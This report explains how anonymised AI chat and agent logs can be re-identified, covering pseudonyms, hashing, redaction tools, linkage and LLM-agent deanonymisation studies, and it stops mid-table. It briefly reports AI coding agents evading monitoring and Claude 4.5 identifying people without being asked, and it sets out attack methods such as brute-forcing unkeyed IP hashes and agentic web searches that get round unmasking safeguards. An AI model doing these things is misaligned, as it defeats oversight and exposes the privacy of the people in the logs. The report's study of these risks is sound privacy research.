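# Re-identification risk in anonymised AI interaction logs: what k-anonymity and differential privacy guarantee

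## What do logs of AI use contain, and what counts as re-identifying someone?

Developers of AI systems keep interaction logs, which record the text that users and models exchange, the actions the models take, the times of use and account details. Before sharing logs with outsiders, developers usually try to anonymise them, which means altering them so that nobody can tell whom they concern. Re-identification means connecting a record, or a fact drawn from it, to a particular person. Common protections include pseudonyms, which replace names or accounts with codes, and redaction, which removes or replaces identifying passages in text. Two others are k-anonymity, which requires each combination of identifying details in a table to appear in at least k records, and differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data, such as one conversation, can change the results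 of an analysis.

Outside researchers want the logs so they can measure how often AI models cause harm in real use, since laboratory tests show only what harm a model could do. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) argued that lawmakers need usage data to tell which of the many predicted risks deserve their limited resources. Safety researchers need this data too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of real sessions with AI coding tools, and the research group Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring by the AI in 1.9% of those sessions.

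In an invented transcript, a nurse in a town of 8,000 people asks a chatbot to help her answer a written warning. She pastes in the email from her manager, with her full name and work address at the top. She says she is 52, has run the night shift at the town's only dialysis unit for eleven years, and fell out with the manager over the Christmas rota. Near the end she asks whether lithium, which she has taken since her thirties, could be causing the tremor that the warning mentions.

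Her name and email address are direct identifiers, because each names her by itself. The town, her job, her age and her eleven years of service are quasi-identifiers, which can identify her in combination. Many people are 52 and many are dialysis nurses, but a town of that size may have only one 52-year-old dialysis nurse. Even if her name and email address are deleted, anyone who works at the unit will still recognise her. A colleague would do this using side information, which is whatever an attacker already knows or can look up about a target. In this case, it is who works nights and who quarrelled about the rota. A stranger could learn some of this from a staff page on the hospital's website. The lithium does little to identify her, but it is what she would least like a reader to find out.

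### What a log holds besides the text

OpenAI collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also receives the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the date and time of each request, and the device's name and identifiers. Uploaded files, images and audio count as content, as does data from other services the user has connected. An account ID links all of these records to one customer. The nurse's log might show that her account connects from the hospital's network at three in the morning, which would reveal that she works the night shift even if she had never mentioned it.

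AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and opening files, produce more detailed logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of coding agents' work on the software platform GitHub. Each session log contains the prompt, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call (a command or other action by the agent) with its result. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) is a study that asks people to upload their own coding chats. Each upload includes the contents of every file the agent read or wrote, after a program has deleted passwords, keys, user names and email addresses. A one-line request can therefore put the contents of a whole folder into the log. If the nurse had asked an agent to sort the unit's old rotas, the log would also contain her colleagues' names and shifts.

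A log that leaves out the text of prompts and responses can still identify people. Business customers of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent, can stream a record of its activity to their own monitoring systems. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream includes users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they have connected, even if the customer has not turned on content capture. These paths often contain the name of the user, a client or a project. All events that follow from one prompt also share a code, so the customer can reconstruct everything the agent did in response.

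Many of the people in a log, such as the nurse's manager, never used the system. When users connect their address books, OpenAI uploads the contacts, including those of people who do not use its services. *IDP-Bench* (2026) describes a case from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations, in which a journalist pasted in WhatsApp messages containing information about other people to get help with an article. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined 138,000 private conversations donated by 300 users and found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply). The users had agreed to take part, but they could not consent for their relatives and friends.

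### Isolation, linkage and inference

A release of logs can fail in three ways. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), the body of EU privacy regulators, uses these as criteria in its draft guidelines on anonymisation. Whether a failure also makes the logs personal data in law depends partly on who holds them.

*Isolation* means that someone can pick out one record from the rest. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the threshold as enough precision to treat that individual differently. If a developer releases 40,000 transcripts without names, and only one comes from a night nurse on a dialysis unit in a particular town, her record is isolated even if the reader doesn't know her name.

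*Linkage* means matching the record to another record or source about the same person. According to a summary of the draft by another law firm, William Fry, the match only has to be highly likely. A reader who matches the town, job and years of service to an entry on the hospital's staff page has linked the transcript to a name. Matching it to the nurse's other conversations, or to a post she wrote on a nursing forum, would also count as linkage, and each match would supply more details for the next.

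*Inference* means learning something about a person that the released data does not state. The nurse never names her illness, but lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, so a reader will conclude that she has it. The EDPB requires an inference to be specific and meaningful, so a guess that she is often tired would probably not qualify.

Software can draw such inferences in bulk. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages that a language model flagged as stating traits such as the user's age, gender or religion. They then had the same model guess those traits from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases.

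| What the model guessed | F1 of the model | F1 of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

These guesses give an attacker new quasi-identifiers, though no names. The guesses are unreliable, since the model mistook about half of the women for men.

Re-identification can mean finding out who wrote a record or learning something new about a person one already knows. A stranger who reads about the nurse's medication in her transcript can use the staff page to find her name. Her manager already knows her name, her job and the quarrel, so he can search the release for "dialysis" and learn her medication. He may not even need to find her record. If a published table shows that all five users at the dialysis unit who asked about a drug asked about lithium, and he knows she was one of the five, he learns that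 she asked about lithium without knowing which record is hers. Each case counts as re-identification because it links a fact from the logs to a particular person. A protection that hides names, or hides which record belongs to whom, may stop the stranger but not the manager.

### The forms in which logs leave a developer

Developers and researchers release logs in forms that run from the full text to text that no user ever wrote.

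| Form | What a recipient would see of the nurse | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Everything, including the pasted email | Consent, contracts and secure storage; the text stays as it is |
| Redacted transcripts | The whole story, with placeholders for her name and email address | Redaction, with a pseudonym for the account |
| Labels per conversation | "Dispute at work; question about medication", with a date and perhaps a country | Pseudonyms; k-anonymity is possible, because labels form a table |
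| Cluster summaries | One line on health workers who want help with disciplinary letters, and a count | A minimum group size, which drops any group with too few conversations or accounts |
| Noisy statistics | The share of conversations about medication, slightly altered at random | Differential privacy |
| Synthetic transcripts | An invented employee in an invented dispute | Differential privacy when the generating model learns from real logs, or no formal guarantee |

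Researchers mostly get raw transcripts through donation. Karnam and colleagues asked their 300 participants to request their own data from OpenAI and pass it on. They did not collect the file containing profile details. They store the rest on secure servers, do not share it, and will delete it within three years of the project's end. Publishers usually redact data that anyone may download. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran one program over every prompt and response to detect names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to detect passwords and access keys. Some publishers withhold the text altogether. TraceLab, a collection of coding-agent logs that *AgentLogs* discusses, leaves out the prompts, the tool inputs and the agent's output.

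A cluster summary is a model's description of a group of similar conversations, which the recipient reads instead of the conversations themselves. The best-known example is Anthropic's system, called Clio until 2026 and now Anthropic Insights. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes it as using a layer of AI assistants to observe patterns in the data indirectly. Synthetic transcripts come last in the table because no line in them should correspond to a real conversation, though they look just like raw transcripts. The table ranks formats by detail, not safety, since a cluster summary that describes a single conversation may expose more than a transcript about a recipe.

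OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify data from which it has removed identifying details, unless the law requires it to. It also shares such data with third parties, but the promise in its policy covers only OpenAI.

### How much people disclose

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, counted disclosures in conversations that users had shared by public link and that search engines and web archives had picked up. They analysed 100,342 conversations: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google's Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft Copilot. They first used fixed patterns to find items with a regular form, such as phone numbers, and then used a language model to search the users' side of each conversation for details without one, such as an employer or an illness.

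This procedure found private information in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Most of the conversations were with ChatGPT, where the share was 7%; for Gemini it was 10% and for Copilot 37%. Of the 9,623 separate findings, 3,485 concerned location, 2,217 concerned personal details such as names, jobs and family, and 327 concerned health. Mollaeefar and colleagues rated three quarters of the findings as low risk, typically a single quasi-identifier, and 23% as high or critical. Disclosures were more common in long conversations. Of the 2,036 conversations long enough to need splitting before analysis, 20% contained a disclosure, and 60% of the disclosures in these fell in the last quarter of the conversation. The nurse's question about lithium fits this pattern, since it comes after the work problem has been described.

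The paper treats 8% as a lower bound because people had thought these conversations fit to share. A check of the detector also suggests that the figure is low. Three privacy experts read a sample of 200 conversations, and the detector had caught 69% of those in which they saw a disclosure. The experts found disclosures in 31 of the 117 conversations it had passed as clean, though the sample was stratified, so this last rate does not apply to the whole collection. The detector reported location about twice as often as the experts did, frequently because of a bare city name, and it missed many job titles and employers, which are the sort of detail that would identify the nurse.

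Private histories support this conclusion. In the donated conversations that Karnam and colleagues examined, 35% contained personal data, and the share was above half for job searches, email drafting and health questions. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Part of the gap between 8% and 35% arises because Zaman and Garimella also counted habits, moods and religion, and because they measured the share of messages rather than conversations. The types of information disclosed are more informative than the total. Of the messages they flagged, 2% contained personal identifiers, another 2% account credentials, 25% details of jobs and education, and 11% location. Users also disclosed information at a nearly even pace, with 52% of a typical user's disclosures falling in the first half of the history. An account that someone has used for two years will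 therefore hold far more quasi-identifiers than any single conversation in it.

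## What do pseudonyms and redaction leave behind?

Pseudonyms and redaction mainly deal with direct identifiers, and they leave most quasi-identifiers where they were.

### Lookup tables, hashes and keys

The simplest pseudonym comes from a lookup table. The developer gives each account a random code, such as U-48213, replaces the account name with it throughout the log, and keeps a table that pairs the two. Because the code is random, a recipient without the table cannot use it to identify the account. But anyone who steals the table, or obtains it through a court, can undo every pseudonym.

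A hash function removes the need for the table. It turns any input into a string of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation, so a developer can hash each user's IP address and publish only the result.

Hashing an identifier fails to hide it when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can hash them all in 4.3 seconds and then look up each published hash in the results. There are too many possible email addresses for this, but an attacker can hash a list of known ones, such as a hospital's staff directory, and see which appear in the release.

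A keyed hash prevents the search by mixing a secret key, a long random number, into the calculation. An attacker who doesn't know the key cannot compute the hash of any address, and a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess. Anyone who has the key can still run the four-second search, so the developer must keep it from the recipients of the data and from anyone who might pass it to them. If the developer destroys the key after the release and deletes the original logs, it can no longer reverse the pseudonyms either.

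### One code for all of a person's records

Even a pseudonym that nobody can reverse links all of one person's records. Suppose the nurse also asks the chatbot about her son's school, a half-marathon she has entered and a cover letter for a new job. Each conversation alone might fit hundreds of people, but linked by one pseudonym they form a profile that probably fits only her. If redaction misses her name in the cover letter, anyone who reads the log can tell that she also asked the question about lithium.

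The best-known case is from August 2006, when the internet company AOL published searches by about 650,000 customers for researchers to use. AOL had replaced each username with a number. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the New York Times's account of how its reporters identified user No. 4417749. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the last name Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers.

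The reporters needed only the searches and the knowledge that one person had made them all to identify Arnold. Nobody reversed AOL's number, so a secret key would have made no difference. Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so a reader could also have drawn false conclusions about her own health.

### How redaction tools find names

Personal details with a regular format are the easiest to find. A pattern rule can match an email address by its @ sign and a card number by its digits. Names have no such format, so tools rely on named-entity recognition, in which a model uses the surrounding words to label each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes how Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, combines the two methods. Presidio can replace what it finds with a placeholder, a hash or a mask.

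OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model that can run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it scores each token (a word or part of a word) against eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that it labels "Ben Morgan" as one name. Users can set it to redact more readily, which catches more identifiers but also deletes more harmless text.

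None of the eight categories covers jobs, employers or illnesses. In the nurse's transcript, the filter should remove her name and email address, and perhaps the town. It would probably leave the dialysis unit, the night shift, the eleven years, the quarrel over the rota and the lithium. De Bourcy and colleagues designed the filter to keep context that is not strongly tied to a person, and they warn users not to treat its output as anonymous.

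### What a small miss rate adds up to

Suppose a tool catches 98% of identifiers and its misses are independent. The chance that it catches all 20 identifiers in a transcript is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of such transcripts would therefore keep at least one identifier, or about 13,000 in a release of 40,000. If a pseudonym links five of these transcripts from the same person, there are 100 identifiers to catch, and the chance that at least one remains rises to 87%.

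| Share of identifiers caught | Chance of at least one miss among 20 | Chance of at least one miss among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 33% | 87% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

Real misses are correlated. A tool that fails on an unusual name in one sentence will often fail on it in the next, so fewer transcripts leak than the formula predicts, but the leaks affect certain people more than others. De Bourcy and colleagues report that Privacy Filter is more likely to miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and initials. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested language models and other detectors on ambiguous names, which a reader could take for something other than a person. Most of the detectors found nearly all the common names used for comparison but missed about 20–40% of the ambiguous ones. They also sometimes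 caught a name in one sentence and missed it in another with the same structure, and one miss is enough to reveal the name.

### Measured detection rates

Detectors can realistically catch 98% of email addresses, but that rate is optimistic for many other identifiers. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared their own detector with three others on two collections of mostly invented text. They set each detector to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of real chatbot conversations for any one type of identifier. All four caught at least 98% of email addresses. Privacy Filter caught 95% of phone numbers in one collection and 87% in the other. A detector from NVIDIA caught more than 99% of credit card numbers in the collection drawn from the same dataset as its training examples, but only 69% in the other. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool's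 published score will hold for their own logs.

Longer documents and other languages are harder to redact. In *RedactionBench* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues tested 35 models on 200 documents, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed identifiers and needless redactions. The best models averaged 0.71, and Privacy Filter scored 0.58. *REDACT* (2026) covers 25 languages, and its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an F1 of 0.636. Rule-based tools did worst on the most sensitive details and on those the text did not state word for word.

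People also disagree about what a tool should remove. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants agreed with the benchmark on 89% of the details it classed as always unsafe to share, but on 48% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. The nurse's eleven years of service would belong to the second group, because that detail is harmless in most documents but revealing in hers.

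Detection rates also count every identifier equally, although a missed date of birth reveals far more than a missed gender. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured re-identification instead. They drew 100 profiles from US census survey data and had a language model write a text about each person, such as a record of a medical appointment or a chat with an AI. Each text contained one direct identifier and five quasi-identifiers that together nearly singled out one person in the country. After 12 tools had redacted the texts, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, tried to recover the identifiers. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers to give a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right American.

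| Redaction tool | Re-identified, details written plainly | Re-identified, details written in unusual ways | Re-identified, details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

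When the details were written plainly, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. When spellings or formats were unusual, the tools also missed many direct identifiers. Azure did best partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. In a smaller test of three languages, with plainly written details, the rate after Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three.

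The benchmark also confirms that misses accumulate. One tool, which randomly swaps words for similar ones, missed 33% of direct identifiers when each text had only one. When each text had five, it left at least one in 94% of texts, somewhat more than the 86% expected if misses were independent.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one model redacts a text and another attacks it, repeatedly. Given a full list of the 15 kinds of detail to hide, the method cut re-identification to 2% for plainly written details, but the rate was 44% when the list included only five of them. A developer preparing real logs will rarely know in advance which details could identify each user, and a list is unlikely to include something as specific as a quarrel over a Christmas rota.

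These percentages are better for comparing tools than for predicting what would happen to a real release, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people who were easy to single out. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by late 2026. Newer models may redact better, but attackers can also use them to re-identify people.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Two of the most widely used public collections of chatbot conversations handle pseudonyms in opposite ways. The first, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), contains about a million conversations from people who were given free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. The researchers used Presidio and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in ten or more languages. They published each conversation with its time, the user's country and state, some browser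 details, and a hash of the IP address.

Zhao and colleagues do not mention a secret key. If they used none, anyone could recover the IPv4 addresses in seconds with the search described above. An IP address does not name anyone, but it could show that the nurse was writing from the hospital. Zhao and colleagues argue that hashed addresses and state-level locations make it "not feasible" to trace a conversation to a person, but their argument does not cover what people disclose in the text.

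Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the hashes to link one user's conversations, and several have done so. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later, larger release of WildChat to study how people's use of chatbots changes over time. After excluding addresses that many people seemed to share, the study had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million hashed addresses, an average of 1.4 each, so most addresses had only one conversation. Heavier users are more exposed. *PromptPrint* (2026) used the hashes to collect 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users and treated their way of writing prompts as a biometric, like a voice. Linking doesn't require technical skill. *WildVis* (2024) describes a public search tool that lets people click on a hashed address to see its conversations.

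*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses. The released data includes the text of each conversation, a conversation ID, the model's name, and labels for language and unsafe content, but no IP addresses or user IDs. The researchers also made their "best efforts" to remove conversations that contained personal information.

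LMSYS, the group behind the dataset, says on the dataset's information page that a partner's software also replaced people's names with NAME_1, NAME_2 and so on. These labels still let a reader tell the people in a conversation apart. The page describes no such replacement for phone numbers or employers, and LMSYS warns there of occasional errors. Researchers can apply for the raw text, and everyone who downloads the dataset must agree not to identify anyone in it.

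### Does dropping the pseudonym separate a person's conversations?

Without a user code, only the text could connect the nurse's question about lithium to her cover letter. It may do so, since people return to the same subjects and write in similar ways. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* with a benchmark called PromptAnonBench. Some services pass prompts to an AI provider without the customer's name or IP address, and they studied whether the provider could still recognise customers who had used it before under their own accounts.

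Pham and colleagues used 172,509 WildChat conversations from 25,357 users and 3,989 sessions from 146 users in SWE-chat, the collection of sessions with coding agents. They grouped the WildChat conversations by hashed IP address and browser details, and the SWE-chat sessions by GitHub username or project name. The attacker saw none of these labels on the conversations it had to identify. They also deleted file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the SWE-chat prompts, because these would have revealed the answer.

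They then sorted each collection by date. The most recent quarter of the conversations served as the anonymous prompts, and the attacker knew who had written the earlier ones. An embedding model from Google turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. In the simplest attack, the attacker finds the known conversation whose numbers are closest to those of the anonymous one and names its author. Many anonymous users have no earlier conversations to match, so the attacker names nobody if the match is not convincing enough.

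The attacker's threshold for accepting a match determines the false acceptance rate, which is the share of users without a history for whom the attacker wrongly names someone at least once. With this rate held to 10%, Pham and colleagues correctly identified at least one conversation for about 50–75% of the SWE-chat users who had a history, and for up to about 10% of those in WildChat. Random guessing achieved no more than 5% on SWE-chat and 1% on WildChat.

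The SWE-chat result comes from only about 30 test users, so it amounts to between 15 and 22 people. With 30 people, a rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 78%. The WildChat figure is more precise because its tests had between about 500 and 1,500 users. The gap between the collections is not surprising, since SWE-chat has 27 conversations per user, compared with 7 in WildChat, and far fewer people to choose from. Developers may also work on the same project for months. The nurse would resemble them if she often asked about dialysis and her rota.

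Pham and colleagues tested the attack with older histories by leaving a gap of a quarter or half of the collection between the known conversations and the anonymous ones. Success fell as the gap grew, but it stayed well above chance. In one example from WildChat, with more than 40,000 candidates, the attack linked two conversations written five months apart. A longer history did not always help the attacker, because it also added more people to choose from.

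Rewriting the prompts did little to stop the attack. One defence put every prompt into the same formal style. Another used a language model to replace names, organisations, projects and places with placeholders and to remove emoji, catchphrases and odd punctuation. Neither greatly reduced the share of users identified. A third replaced words one by one with random alternatives until a language model judged 53% of the SWE-chat conversations unusable, but the attacker still identified about 40–50% of the users. The attack succeeds if it matches any one of a person's conversations, so a defence has to work on all of them. The embeddings also capture what a conversation is about, which a useful rewrite has to preserve.

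The attacker in these tests already holds conversations with names attached. A provider has these for everyone with an account, but most outside researchers who receive a release do not. They can still try to group the conversations by author without knowing who the authors are. Pham and colleagues tested this too, scoring the groups from 0 to 1 on how well they kept each author's conversations together and other people's out. The best methods scored about 0.45–0.6 on SWE-chat and 0.4–0.5 on WildChat, against 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups. This grouping partly restores the links between conversations that a pseudonym would have provided, but with many errors, and an outsider would still have to find a name, for instance by searching the web for details in the text.

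Some outsiders hold identified histories. An employer that records its staff's prompts could compare them with a public release. Anyone who downloads SWE-chat could do the same with its sessions, which can be traced to GitHub accounts or projects.

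## How often are people identified from redacted transcripts?

An outside attacker with no named conversations to compare with a release can still search the web for the people in it, and a language model with a search tool can now do most of the searching and matching. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task into four steps. The model extracts clues from the text, such as a job, a town or an unusual project. It then searches for people who fit those clues, and compares the most promising candidates with what the text reveals about its author. Last, it rates its confidence in the match, and the attacker discards any match rated below a chosen level.

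If a redaction tool missed the town in the nurse's transcript, the model or a human reader could find her through the hospital's staff page. Without the town, the model would have to choose among hundreds of dialysis units. It might still identify her if a pseudonym linked this transcript to her question about the half-marathon, since race organisers often publish runners' names and ages.

### Interviews about AI at work

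Much of the evidence comes from a single dataset. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews conducted by an AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer about how people use AI in their jobs. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative work and 1,000 from the general workforce. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. The interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project, and published research is easy to look up.

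In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one model to pick out the 24 of 125 scientists who mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for publications that matched each interview and rated each candidate from "very low" to "very high". Seven interviews received a "very high" match. Li checked these matches by hand and accepted six, because the methods, results, timelines and team members all agreed. In the seventh, the main project was probably still under review, though the model had found earlier papers by much the same team. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

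The six matches link interviews to works, which can have more than one author. Some of the works were theses, which identify a single person, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. A colleague could probably still tell which of them was speaking.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists from the same dataset who had talked about past research. It named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine names correct and rejected two because details in the transcripts contradicted them. Nobody checked the names with the participants, so neither this count nor Li's is certain.

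Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, attacked all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced 124 candidates with high or very high confidence (9.9% of the interviews), but only 61 of these were named individuals. In another 60 the model had found the Anthropic dataset online, and in three it had found a business. Wen and Li then repeated the attack on the 61 up to four times, and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of the four runs, at least twice with high confidence. They also reran the 60 dataset cases, 11 of which now produced a person and went through the same check. In total, 43 matches passed, or 3.4% of the interviews.

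| Interviews attacked | Matches accepted | Share of those attacked | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 25% | Compared transcripts with publications |
| 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | Compared transcripts with academic profiles |
| All 1,250 participants | 43 | 3.4% | Repeated the attack and kept stable answers |

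The first two rates are high largely because the researchers chose interviews that were likely to be identifiable. As a share of all 125 scientists, the same matches come to 5% and 7%. Wen and Li also confirmed more identities among the scientists than among the other groups, and they confirmed only three among the 125 creative workers.

The 3.4% figure could be too high or too low. Repeating an attack removes guesses that change between runs, but a model can make the same mistake three times, and there is no list of true names to check against. Wen and Li also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of this work, so a stronger model might identify more people.

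A less direct attack asked the model only to find public works that matched details in the interview, without telling it to identify anyone. It found 27 of the 43 people, so a safeguard that blocks explicit requests to unmask someone would not have prevented most of the matches.

Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the dataset came out. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticised collaborators, or described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid.

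### Tests in which the researchers know the answer

To measure how often an attack is wrong, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, deleted names, links and usernames from the summary, and gave the redacted summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly.

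The attack correctly named 67% of the findable people (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). An attacker who demands more confidence before accepting a name usually gains precision and loses recall.

The same agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life and gave five wrong names. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified 9 and gave one wrong name. All these users had revealed their identities somewhere, so they had probably been less careful in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous.

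Lermen and colleagues then tested whether a model could match people between two large collections without searching the web. In each test, the attacker had to find the people from a set of profiles among thousands of candidates.

| What the attack matched | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
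| A Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, with a year between them | 10,000 | 67% | 38% |
| A Reddit user's posts in a large film forum to posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

In the LinkedIn test, an older method that scores overlaps between lists of attributes had a recall of only 0.1%. Language models did better because they could use any detail in the text. The 45% in the same test may be too high, since a separate analysis in the paper gives 33% for the same precision and number of candidates. The film test was harder because the attacker saw only opinions about films, but recall at 90% precision still rose from 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

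Wen and Li built a test closer to AI transcripts. They had a model write invented interviews about AI at work for 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities, using facts from each person's public web pages. They then redacted direct identifiers, and the attacking models could not see the original Reddit posts. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47–48% of the people.

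The main difficulty was finding the right person on the web. Once someone's name had appeared in a search result, the models identified that person 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found the name for only 53% of the transcripts. Without web access, three models that anyone can download still named 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

The identification rate depended heavily on occupation. Averaged over all set-ups, the models named 51% of professors with high confidence but only 6% of actors. Universities publish each professor's field, employer and papers, whereas an actor shares credits with a large cast. These rates do not apply to the general public, because Wen and Li chose only people with web pages about them.

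People can also be identified from real search histories long after their release. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the 2006 AOL searches in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names, and selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated ten of them with public evidence. Because they chose the 40 histories for their rich detail, this 25% rate cannot be generalised to all AOL customers.

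Ko and colleagues also found that a model may identify someone without being asked. In a controlled test with invented records, they gave agents an anonymised source, a second source with names, and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 connected the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A safety researcher who asks an agent to study a set of logs could therefore receive a name by accident.

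### How much of this applies to ordinary chats?

A typical chat contains much less information that an attacker could use than an interview does. In the WildChat conversations that Pham and colleagues studied, users wrote a median of 45 words. In Wen and Li's invented interviews, which are similar in length to the real ones, people give about 800 words of answers, starting with a description of their job. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may disclose nothing that an attacker could search for. Pham and colleagues' linking attack also did much worse on WildChat than on coding sessions.

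A complete chat history contains more clues. Zaman and Garimella used a model to guess the country, gender and age of people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, but did not try to name anyone. Most donors had disclosed a good deal about themselves, though the researchers removed their most explicit messages before using the model.

The donated files had probably also lost most of their place names. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a collection with the same number of users from the same four countries, in which software replaced names, locations and phone numbers with labels as soon as the files arrived. If this is the same collection, as seems likely, the model inferred most users' countries from other signs, such as language. It identified the country of 81% of the Brazilians, most of whom wrote in Portuguese. When it got a country or gender right, it usually needed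 no more than the first 5% of the user's messages.

Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It took fluent English as a sign of an American and technical skill as a sign of a man or a Westerner, so it identified only 53% of the Pakistani users as Pakistani. It also placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. For many users, an attacker who relied on these guesses would search among the wrong people. This protects those users somewhat but could direct suspicion at others.

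For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella tested more sensitive traits. The model's F1 was 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference. The religion score is less alarming than it looks because about 80% of Indians are Hindu, and always answering "Hindu" in a sample with that share would also score 0.71.

Even correct guesses that someone is a Brazilian woman aged 25 to 34 leave millions of candidates. Such guesses help an attacker mainly when combined with a rarer detail, such as a specialised job. The 3.4% from Anthropic's interviews is therefore a doubtful guide to chat logs. A random chat is probably harder to trace than an interview, but two years of chats under one pseudonym may well be easier to trace.

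### What happens when most people have no public profile

In the matching tests above, every target had a true match to find. In a real release, many people will have no web page that could identify them, and an attack that names someone anyway must be wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of people in the release who have a findable profile. T is the share of those people whom the attack names correctly, and W is the share whom it names incorrectly. F is the share of people without a findable profile to whom the attack assigns a name.

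If one person in ten has a findable profile, a release of 40,000 transcripts from different people includes 4,000 people with findable profiles. An attack that gives the right name for 25% of them (T) and a wrong name for 3% (W) produces 1,000 correct names and 120 wrong ones. If it also names somebody for 3% of the other 36,000 people (F), it adds 1,080 wrong names. Precision is then 45%, because 1,000 of the 2,200 names are correct.

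| Share with a findable profile | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
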